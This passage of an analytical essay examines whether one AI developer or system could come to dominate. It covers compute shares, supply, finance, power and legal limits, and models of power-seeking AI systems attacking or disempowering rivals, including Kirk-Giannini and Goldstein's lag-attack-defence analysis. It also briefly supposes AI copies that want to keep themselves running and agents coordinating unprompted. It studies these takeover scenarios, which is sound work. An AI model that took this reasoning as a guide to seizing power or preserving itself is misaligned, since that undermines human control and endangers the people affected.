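A developer that rented most of the world's chips would depend on these owners, some of which compete with it. The owners could raise the rent, refuse to renew, or offer the same capacity to a rival. Renting most of the chips is therefore weaker support for the dominance claim than owning them would be.

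The same chips can also count towards different companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service and shares the revenue. Including those chips would add around a quarter to OpenAI's total, but Microsoft decides how to use them.

#### What has changed since

The 2025 shares are already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those chips, all of one type, have more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

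Anthropic is probably catching up with OpenAI. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expected both companies to roughly quadruple their computing power during the year. If they did, and the world's compute tripled, their combined share rose from 18 percent to about 24 percent.

### From 20 percent to 80 percent in five years

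Epoch AI uses a simple calculation to show how long the two companies could keep growing faster than the world's total compute. Suppose they start with 20 percent of that total between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the total triples. Their share would rise by a third each year, double in about two and a half years, and exceed 80 percent within five.

The world's total includes the two companies, so if they grow faster while the total keeps tripling, everyone else has to grow more slowly. The third column of the table shows how much more slowly. The last column shows what happens if everyone else keeps tripling instead, as in the earlier growth example.

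| Year | The two companies' share if the world's total triples | Everyone else's growth that year | The two companies' share if everyone else triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 percent | | 20 percent |
| 1 | 27 percent | 2.75-fold | 25 percent |
| 2 | 36 percent | 2.64-fold | 31 percent |
| 3 | 47 percent | 2.45-fold | 37 percent |
| 4 | 63 percent | 2.10-fold | 44 percent |
| 5 | 84 percent | 1.28-fold | 51 percent |

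In Epoch AI's version, everyone else's compute grows only 28 percent in the fifth year, after more than doubling in each earlier year. During the sixth year, the two companies would need more compute than the whole world has. If everyone else's compute keeps tripling, the world would need 64 percent more compute after five years than in Epoch AI's version.

The difference is whether the two companies' extra orders increase chip production or take chips from other buyers. In the short run they mostly take chips from other buyers, because a new factory takes years to build. Over five years, manufacturers have time to expand production. The two companies' share would probably reach between 51 and 84 percent if they could keep quadrupling for that long.

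That condition would be hard to meet. The five largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If all AI capital spending grew at that rate from $1 trillion, which Epoch AI estimates is almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, it would reach about $14 trillion after five years. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have used up their room to grow, they can keep quadrupling only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and will otherwise have to slow to the pace of the whole industry.

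The calculation also combines two companies that compete with each other. OpenAI alone, starting from 11 percent of the world's compute and quadrupling its own every year, would need 5.3 years to reach half if the world's total tripled every year, and 7.3 years if everyone else's compute tripled every year. Neither calculation accounts for Anthropic, which has been growing faster.

### Memory and chip packaging

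Manufacturers join an AI chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a process called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a shortage of packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became the main limit. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity for these chips. By May 2026, all three had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

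These shortages limit the whole industry and also make it harder for one buyer to increase its share. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processors. An AI company that needs more processors can outbid makers of phones and laptops, but to get more memory it has to outbid other AI companies.

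A rich buyer can still get ahead by paying for new factories. Large customers have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion, including the machines that print its chips. A company that did this would benefit most if it also won the right to the extra output. But chip suppliers have reason to keep several large customers, since a single dominant one could force down their prices.

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Demand may be growing faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was rising about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, was rising 3.4-fold. If so, the leader would be bidding against many other buyers who also needed more and more chips.

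### Money

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the main limit on AI compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off.

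A separate company, rather than Anthropic, borrows most of that money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt with this protection. They wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without it, though that debt is also riskier because its holders get paid last. Google gives similar support for the data centres, although it competes with Anthropic in AI models.

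Financing a majority of the world's compute would take much more money. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents ran on 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, half of the world's operating compute needed about 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so building that much capacity would cost around $330 billion. Anthropic's lenders would have to be willing to lend nearly seven times as much, and the amount needed for a majority grows every year.

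The industry as a whole is also using up its own cash. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud companies' operating cash flow has been growing about 23 percent a year, a third as fast as their capital spending. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The companies can borrow or sell shares, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion that way.

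The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a projection that meeting demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. The two views are about different amounts of money, since investors can be ready to finance a company's next few data centres but not trillions of dollars' worth.

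Money limits some buyers much more than others. Google can pay for much of its own growth, while Anthropic needs lenders and supporters with stronger finances. Investors can also lose patience. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. But a company with the only human-level system could probably raise more than any AI company has so far, so money would limit it less than its rivals.

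### Power, sites and local opposition

A data centre also needs a site with enough electricity. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, connecting one to the grid can take 18 to 36 months, and getting the transformers can take another 18 to 24. A company that invented a human-level system tomorrow could therefore wait years for power at a new site, and its rivals would probably have equal systems by then.

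The delay applies to everyone who builds on an empty site, so sites that already have power become very valuable. Anthropic avoided part of the delay by working with several developers at once. It plans to use five sites totaling 1.43 gigawatts, the largest with 430 megawatts. A company with enough money can also take over someone else's finished site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Power shortages therefore slow the growth of total compute more than they prevent one company from raising its share.

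The podcast also mentions strong opposition from local communities. People who object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills have little reason to care which company's models it runs, so their opposition mostly slows the whole industry. It could also help companies that already have sites by keeping newcomers out. A company that wanted most of the world's compute would still need permission in many places, although one refusal would not stop it.

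### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which limits buyers by location. China has received only about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022, so no company could obtain a majority of the world's compute with chips located there. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries legally, according to Epoch AI, but sanctions and rules about how they use the chips still apply.

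The export controls free up supply for American companies. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American rules then cut off such sales, and by the second half of 2025 the four American chip designers were taking nearly all the world's supply. According to IFP, a policy institute, American officials must now refuse a Chinese customer's order for chips if they find it would leave less for American buyers. Nvidia expects to sell at least $1 trillion of its two latest generations of chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand, so officials could have grounds to refuse many orders.

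Export controls make it much harder for a Chinese company to get most of the world's compute and slightly easier for an American one. They do nothing to stop one American company from outbidding another.

### Competition law

Competition law, unlike a memory shortage, can apply to one company because it has become too powerful, but a large market share is not illegal in itself. American courts ask whether a company gained or kept a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors. European courts usually presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, and dominant companies face limits on how they may treat customers and rivals.

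A company that rents chips at the market price with money it earns by selling better AI would be fairly safe under antitrust law. Signing exclusive contracts designed to keep chips from its competitors would be riskier. Regulators can also block mergers that would substantially reduce competition, so buying rival developers or cloud companies would be harder than outbidding them for chips. Regulators could also have difficulty deciding what to measure, because a company with half of the world's AI compute might not have half of the market for any particular service.

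Court cases are slow compared with the growth of AI companies. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In the same amount of time, the two companies in Epoch AI's calculation would go from 20 percent to about 60 percent of the world's compute. Governments could act faster by passing new laws or using emergency powers, if they noticed the change early and were willing to hold back a company that much of the economy depended on.

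## Whether a leader could keep rivals from catching up

A company with most of the world's compute could still lose its lead. Any rival with enough chips for one training run could keep developing its own AI system, and if that system were equally capable, the leader would have to share power with the rival. To prevent that, the leader would need a way to force rivals to stop.

### Decisive strategic advantage

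Bostrom calls this power a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to one chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes it as an advantage in technology or anything else large enough for complete world domination. Whoever had it could create a singleton but might choose not to.

A state that could destroy its rivals but would be destroyed in retaliation does not have a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may also require safety from future attacks, and notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

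An AI model can be extremely powerful without giving anyone this advantage. If the company's million copies did more valuable work than all of humanity but served thousands of owners with different aims, they would not act as one force. KatjaGrace thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same guide, estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A developer that spends $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's recent rate on compute alone, would have to become 250 times as productive. A commenter objected that a project might need to overpower only a small, crucial part of the world, or could take what others produce. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's.

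Forecasters also disagree about whether a lead would last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leader, past a certain point, to keep or widen its lead indefinitely. One reason, given in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and the leader could then interfere with its rivals' work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, however, that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems but not against rivals only slightly behind. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several powers because the gaps between competitors are narrow, hardware has physical limits, and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

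Much of this disagreement is about how much the leader could do before the next system was ready to resist.

### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn that question into a comparison of times, in a draft paper written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They imagine two AI systems that both seek power. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. The model has four quantities:

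- Takeoff time (T) runs from a system's creation until it pursues its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag (L) is the time between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (A) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (D) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

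The condition for a unipolar outcome follows in four steps:

1. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, its earliest attack comes at T + A.
2. The second system starts L later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D.
3. The first system prevails if T + A is less than L + T + D.
4. T appears on both sides, so the condition is A < L + D.

Takeoff time doesn't affect whether the defence is ready before the attack, because a slower takeoff delays both equally. If the defender lags by 30 days, an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, then a ten-day takeoff puts the attack on day 30 and the defence on day 50. A thousand-day takeoff puts them on days 1,020 and 1,040, so the defence is still 20 days late.

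This result depends on both systems having the same takeoff time. If the leader needed twelve months and a follower that learned from its methods needed only eight, the follower could start three months late and still finish a month before the leader.

The model also favours the leader. When attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for the first system to win.

#### Two ways to get a probability

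Nobody knows the three remaining times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability. The simpler method uses only guesses about their order from shortest to longest. If an attack takes less time than either the lag or the defence, the first system is certain to win. The sample probabilities below are for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack.

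| Order, longest first | Sample probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | First system prevails |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | First system prevails |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | First system prevails |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | First system prevails |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

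The first four rows add up to 0.92. The remaining 0.08 could go either way, so the probability of a single winner is at least 0.92.

The other method gives each time a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean and a standard deviation (SD) that measures the uncertainty.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability of a single winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Nearly 1 |
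| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

Readers can check the second row by subtracting the attack time from the sum of the other two. The mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The variances add, so the standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4. The first system wins only if the result is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

All these inputs are illustrations rather than measurements, and the times in the second table have no units. The answers can also change a lot with the assumed uncertainty. If every standard deviation in the second row were three times as large, the probability would rise from 0.3 percent to about 18 percent.

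The measured lags of a few months are mostly for open-weight models, and the gap between the best closed models can be much smaller. If the lag were near zero, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether attacking takes less time than defending, and nobody has measured either for systems like these.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The simple model assumes that the first system knows it is first, attacks as soon as it can and has only one rival, and that people do nothing to stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first three assumptions.

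#### A leader that can choose

Let V be the value the leader places on a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, N the value of not attacking, and p the leader's estimate of the chance of success. The leader attacks if p × V + (1 − p) × F is greater than N, or equivalently, if p is greater than (N − F) ÷ (V − F).

For example, suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 60. If failure is worth 50, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure is worth 0, the chance must be above 60 percent, and if failure is worth −100, it must be above 80 percent.

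Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than peace, because a surviving rival could interfere with its plans or overtake it. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. The rival will almost always try to build defenses, even with little chance of finishing them in time, because it loses everything if it is attacked while unprepared.

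The conclusion about the leader depends on its aims. If peace were worth 95 and failure 50, the leader would need a 90 percent chance of success. A system that cared mainly about the near future, or whose goals needed few resources, might value peace that highly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest designing systems this way to make attacks less likely.

They then let either system attack or defend. If the leader is preparing a defence, the second system's attack succeeds only if A + L is less than D, so the lag now works against the attacker. They find that giving both systems this choice changes little. The second system fears that the leader will strike first, and the leader prefers attacking to defending because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence.

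That last comparison is doubtful because it assumes a failed attack would lead to a long hostile relationship, as a successful defence also would. If the rival could retaliate and destroy the leader, failure would be one of the worst possible outcomes, and under the same formula restraint would be the better choice unless success was almost certain.

#### Not knowing who is first

Two rival systems may know that one is six months ahead without knowing which. Suppose an attack takes two months to prepare and a defence takes one. Counting from when the leader starts, its attack is ready at two months and succeeds because the other system's defence isn't ready until seven, while an attack by the system behind is ready at eight months and fails because the leader's defence has been ready since month one. A system with even odds of being ahead therefore has at most a half chance of success, and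 preparing an attack leaves it open to being attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that this uncertainty makes defence more attractive for both systems.

Developers already face some of this uncertainty, since they can't see one another's unreleased models.

#### More than one rival

To end up alone, the leader has to defeat every rival, and the condition A < L + D must hold for each. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks, which makes each one slower. If one of the five largest developers had an independent 92 percent chance of defeating each of the other four, it would defeat all four about 72 percent of the time.

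Assuming that attacks on different rivals succeed or fail independently probably overstates the defenders' chances. Rivals that used similar software, or models distilled from the same source, would share weaknesses, so an attack that worked against one might work against all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a single winner to be less likely when the systems differ.

#### Attacks that might fail

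In the simple model, an attack always works against an unprepared rival and never against a prepared one. Economists who study conflict often make the chance of winning depend on how much each side puts in. In one version, the leader's chance is C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the compute that the leader and the rival put into the conflict, and m measures how strongly an advantage in compute affects the result.

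A leader with 60 percent of the compute, facing a rival with the other 40 percent, would win 60 percent of the time if m is 1, 69 percent if m is 2 and 98 percent if m is 10. A majority of the world's compute could therefore give a leader anything from slightly better than even odds of excluding a rival to near certainty. Nobody knows the value of m for conflicts between AI systems.

This version also makes the speed of takeoff matter again. Bostrom imagines a leader that takes nine months to get from human level to the point where most of its improvement comes from its own work. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence, far beyond any human. A follower six months behind would reach the first point three months after the leader had reached strong superintelligence. In the simple model this gap makes no difference, because a completed defence works against any attacker.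 But the gap could decide the outcome if greater ability improves the odds of winning.

#### People who intervene

The model leaves out human action. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people might decide never to build power-seeking systems, or might detect and disable any that are built. If people can intervene, the length of takeoff matters even when it is the same for both systems, because a slow takeoff gives governments more time to notice what is happening.

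People can also prepare defences before any system is ready to attack. In the model, the second system starts work on its defence only after its own takeoff. If its developers have already found and fixed most of its weaknesses, D could be close to zero, and the leader would have to attack within the lag alone.

Slowing down both attack and defence would also help the defender. With A = 100, D = 50 and L = 51, the defence would be ready after 101, so the leader wins by one unit of time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that if a shortage of resources made attack and defence each take 50 percent longer, the attack would take 150 and the defence would be ready after 126. Speeding both up would help the leader. If better AI made attack and defence ten times as fast but left the lag unchanged, the attack would take 10 and the defence would not be ready until 56.

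### How investment shifts the balance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think, mainly because of research on computer security, that attacks will probably take less time than defences. Part of their evidence comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), which finds that the advantage can move from attackers to defenders as both sides invest more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a defender who builds a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless, because the attacker can go around it, but a complete wall can be very effective. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both sides had had more resources, France might have done better.

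They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender has not found and fixed it. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds a and the defender finds d, the expected number the attacker can still use is a × (N − d) ÷ N. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an attacker that makes an equal effort | Left for an attacker that makes ten times the effort |
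| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with ten times the defender's resources finds ten times as many openings as an attacker with equal resources when the defender has done little to find its own flaws. That advantage almost disappears once the defender has found 90 flaws. A company with most of the world's compute might therefore have little power over a much smaller rival that had checked its own systems thoroughly.

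The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that effort doesn't get less productive, and that nobody introduces new flaws. If both sides used similar tools, they would find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New software would help the attacker by adding flaws, and the attacker may need to find only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is unclear which side automated searching would help in the short term, but they expect it to favour defence in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

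They expect the same pattern in any conflict that meets four conditions:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a weak point.
- Success at one point is worth something, while failure at every point means that the attack fails.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, about twice as many missiles get through. A leader that could choose the kind of conflict would presumably choose one where more investment kept helping the attacker.

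These results make Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for a fast attack weaker in the long run than at the start. Two human-level systems, each with hundreds of thousands of copies, could do far more defensive work than human security teams do. But the leader would want to strike before its rival had done that work, while offence still had the advantage.

An advantage for offence also affects how often wars happen. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter attacks. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. The worst case is in between, where states must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large.

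### Reasons not to attack

#### Retaliation

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it didn't use them to disable the Soviet Union. Commenters on KatjaGrace's guide disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an early attack might have led to American domination of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to an atomic attack by overrunning the rest of Europe.

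This case may be a poor guide to AI systems. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain AI systems. For instance, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A system that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would be indifferent to that bet and would accept it at slightly better odds.

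Even a system that accepted such bets would have to consider retaliation by states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a country probably wouldn't go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research if it seemed harmless. But it says states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. *Against racing to AGI* points out that developers can't currently protect a data centre from sabotage or military attack by a well-equipped state, or keep such a state from stealing a model. An attack could badly set back a leader that depended on a few large data centres.

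#### Hidden rivals

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), notes that the leader may not know about every competitor. Bostrom also thinks it would be hard to trace small projects designed to be secret from the start. An attack that defeated four known rivals but missed a fifth would not produce a unipolar outcome, and it would alert the survivor to prepare. Searching for hidden rivals first would make the attack take longer and give known rivals more time to finish their defences.

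The chips needed for training limit how much a project can hide, unless somebody has stolen or published the weights.

Wu also argues that gaining the ability to resist domination usually takes less time than gaining the ability to dominate. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission, and even then it did not control the world. In the model's terms, Wu expects long attack times and short defence times. One historical case is weak evidence for this, and software can spread much faster than factories can make bombs.

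#### Trade

A leader that attacks and fails could lose its trading partners. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this penalty to be larger when more systems can impose sanctions and when the systems are good at different things, since each then gains more from trade. If the leader depends on a rival's chip factories, for example, it has a reason to keep the peace until it can replace them.

The leader's reason for restraint is weaker if a successful attacker could take over the factories intact, and it could disappear if the leader grew enough to become self-sufficient.

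#### Bargains

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some agreement to fighting. Suppose two systems are competing for resources worth 100, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. On average, a war would leave the leader with 70 and its rival with 10. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the leader between 70 and 90.

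The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that rational states may still fight because they have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would apply to competing AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar obstacles to agreements between AI systems and people, partly because it is hard to measure what an AI system can do or understand how it works.

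Trust is especially difficult when the leader is getting stronger. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 85 from a war, and a deal that gave it 75 would no longer keep it from fighting. The rival can foresee this, so it has little reason to make concessions now.

A bargain could still last if the systems could check each other's intentions, or if their owners could enforce it. Otherwise, a rival that expects its position to worsen has a reason to act early. This danger doesn't arise in the model, because the second system can do nothing until its own takeoff ends. But a government that owned the second system could use the forces it already had before then.

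## How many advanced AI systems to expect

The number of AI systems that end up sharing power depends on how many are built and how many rivals the first one fails to defeat. The numbers of copies, models, controlling organisations and independent sets of aims need separate forecasts, because the same change can raise one and lower another.

The number of AI copies can grow while the number of different models shrinks. Suppose ten banks each train a model, perhaps with its own set of aims, and run 100,000 copies of it. Then a developer offers a better model that costs less per copy. All ten banks switch to it, and the lower cost leads each bank to run 500,000 copies. The total rises from 1 million copies to 5 million, all of the same model. There are probably fewer independent sets of aims too, since a single training process now shapes every copy.

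Cheap copying pushes the market toward developers with many customers, because they can spread a large training budget over many copies. A rival with few customers can't offer an equally good model at the same price.

Copies are the easiest of the four to forecast because the supply of chips limits their number. Li and Bye estimated that the world's newest chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using leading models. There are far fewer models and developers.

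### Distinct models

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected how many notable models would take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Notable models include those that set a new state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to exceed the threshold, in February 2025. The projection's three scenarios differ mainly in how much developers invest.

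| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Models near the largest training run in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 | 56 |

The last column counts models released that year with more than a tenth of the largest run's training compute. Its counts are much smaller than those in the column before it, which uses a fixed threshold while the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario, or nearly 100-fold in three years. By 2030, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be about average among notable models. The earlier column's totals are also cumulative, so they include models that developers may have retired.

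For the dominance claim, 11 is therefore more useful than 235, though less certain. Epoch AI found only a weak historical trend in the number of models near the frontier, and considers the historical median of three a reasonable guess for any given year.

Epoch AI counts training runs. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 more post-training, so the two count as one model. This rule works well for measuring compute but less well for counting how many different aims AI systems have. Two companies could train the same open-weight model further in opposite directions, and both versions would still count as one model. One company could also train two models from scratch with the same aims, and they would count as two.

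The number of models has also grown faster than the number of developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, up from one when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold. About a dozen developers made the 33 models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

### Developers near the frontier

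The number of developers near the frontier changed from month to month in 2026. At the start of June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored above 50 on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By mid-July, Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot had joined them. The top three models then came from three different developers and scored within three points of each other.

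In late October the frontier looked much narrower. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a best score of 58. Google's best model scored 50 and Moonshot's 46. Part of the change came from the index's new, harder tests, most of which had private questions or answers. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version of the index and by 12 on the new one. This fits the earlier finding that followers do better on public tests.

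Three weeks later, Google had a model that scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's newest model scored about two points higher, and Anthropic's ranked first. Google had been seventh among developers in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), so even a low rank is a poor predictor of who will be near the top a few months later.

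The count also depends on the task. In October, five developers each had the best model on at least one of the index's nine tests. For example, Moonshot led a test of work in a computer terminal, and Meta led one on reading documents.

Long periods with a single leader have become rarer. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Newcomers still struggle to reach the frontier, however. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that in October 2026 the best models from the startup Thinking Machines scored about 25 on a version of the Artificial Analysis index where the top five scored 54 to 58. Three to six seems a reasonable estimate of how many developers could build a leading system over the next few years, unless a government merges some of them or one pulls far ahead.

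### One, a few or a great many

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group behind AI 2027, expects a small number of different AIs, each with a great many copies. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that one to five companies would own giant networks of data centres, possibly in coordination with their governments. Every company would have one to three smartest AIs and run a million copies of each. That makes one to 15 different AIs, which he sums up as about ten minds that would "decide almost everything" if they were superintelligent. His main reason is that training runs and data centres bring large returns to scale.

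Kokotajlo describes an alternative in which AI progress happens gradually across millions or billions of small clusters of chips, some owned by individuals. He thinks this would take early regulation and international coordination, and considers it less realistic than keeping a few AIs and changing who chooses their values. If developers learned to give an AI exactly the values they wanted, a few chief executives might choose for everyone. He would prefer a democratic process in which everyone votes, which would spread power among billions of people without increasing the number of AIs.

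The evidence from 2026 fits Kokotajlo's estimate of the number of companies fairly well, though theft could make the estimate too low. He says security staff at AI companies have told him that Chinese spies could probably steal the companies' models if they really wanted to. A theft would increase the number of organisations controlling advanced AI, but not the number of different AIs.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of unified agents. He expected developers to build a large collection of these services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some services would help people build better ones, so AI research could speed up without a self-improving agent. There could then be thousands of very capable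 systems, none with lasting aims of its own.

Drexler was partly right, since most copies today do a limited job for a customer and then stop. But a single general model now does many of the tasks that could have gone to separate specialised systems, so the services are less independent than they look. Customers also have a reason to give agents longer, less closely specified jobs, because supervising every step takes time. The agents that METR investigated in 2026 coordinated without being told to, which suggests that limiting each agent's task may not be enough to limit what a group of them does.

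Hanson expects lasting competition among many systems because he thinks progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread between teams, and rarely from one insight that a single team can keep to itself. Wu also thinks competition could last, and defines it as a situation in which AI systems have different goals and none can destroy or control the others. A breakthrough usually rests on scientific knowledge that other teams share, so those teams may soon be able to repeat it. The leader could also reach a bottleneck and improve very slowly while the others catch up.

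Wu adds that AI systems need a lot of energy, which slows a leader's growth. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo used about 164 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a person. The comparison is a poor guide to today's systems, because many copies of a language model can share the same chips.

Wu also thinks a great many systems could appear if a small team or one person could build an AI that then improved itself. The cost of leading training runs and the low scores of newcomers such as Thinking Machines suggest that most teams still can't build one.

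A small number of systems could be fairly stable if the weaker ones worked together. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of the world's compute and four rivals have 15 percent each. Together, the rivals have 60 percent. If growth speeds up with size, they could outgrow the leader by pooling their resources, like Davidson's trading countries. They would need to trust each other and unite before the leader could attack.

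### Three developers with two models each

Suppose three developers each have two human-level models and run ten million copies of each model.

| Unit | Count | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running copies | 60 million | More chips or cheaper inference |
| Distinct models | 6 | New training runs, or the retirement of old models |
| Controlling organisations | 3 | Mergers, government takeovers, theft or published weights |
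| Independent sets of aims | Anywhere from 1 to 60 million | What training leaves in the weights, and whom the copies serve |

Sixty million copies is within Li and Bye's range, so the world's newest chips could run that many if human-level models need no more computing power than today's leading agents.

There are six sets of aims if each training run produces its own lasting goal for the world. There might be three if each developer trains both of its models to want the same things, and one if all three developers' methods lead to the same goal. But if training leaves every copy wanting to keep itself running, there are 60 million competing aims. If the copies only want to serve their customers, the number depends on how many customers have conflicting interests.

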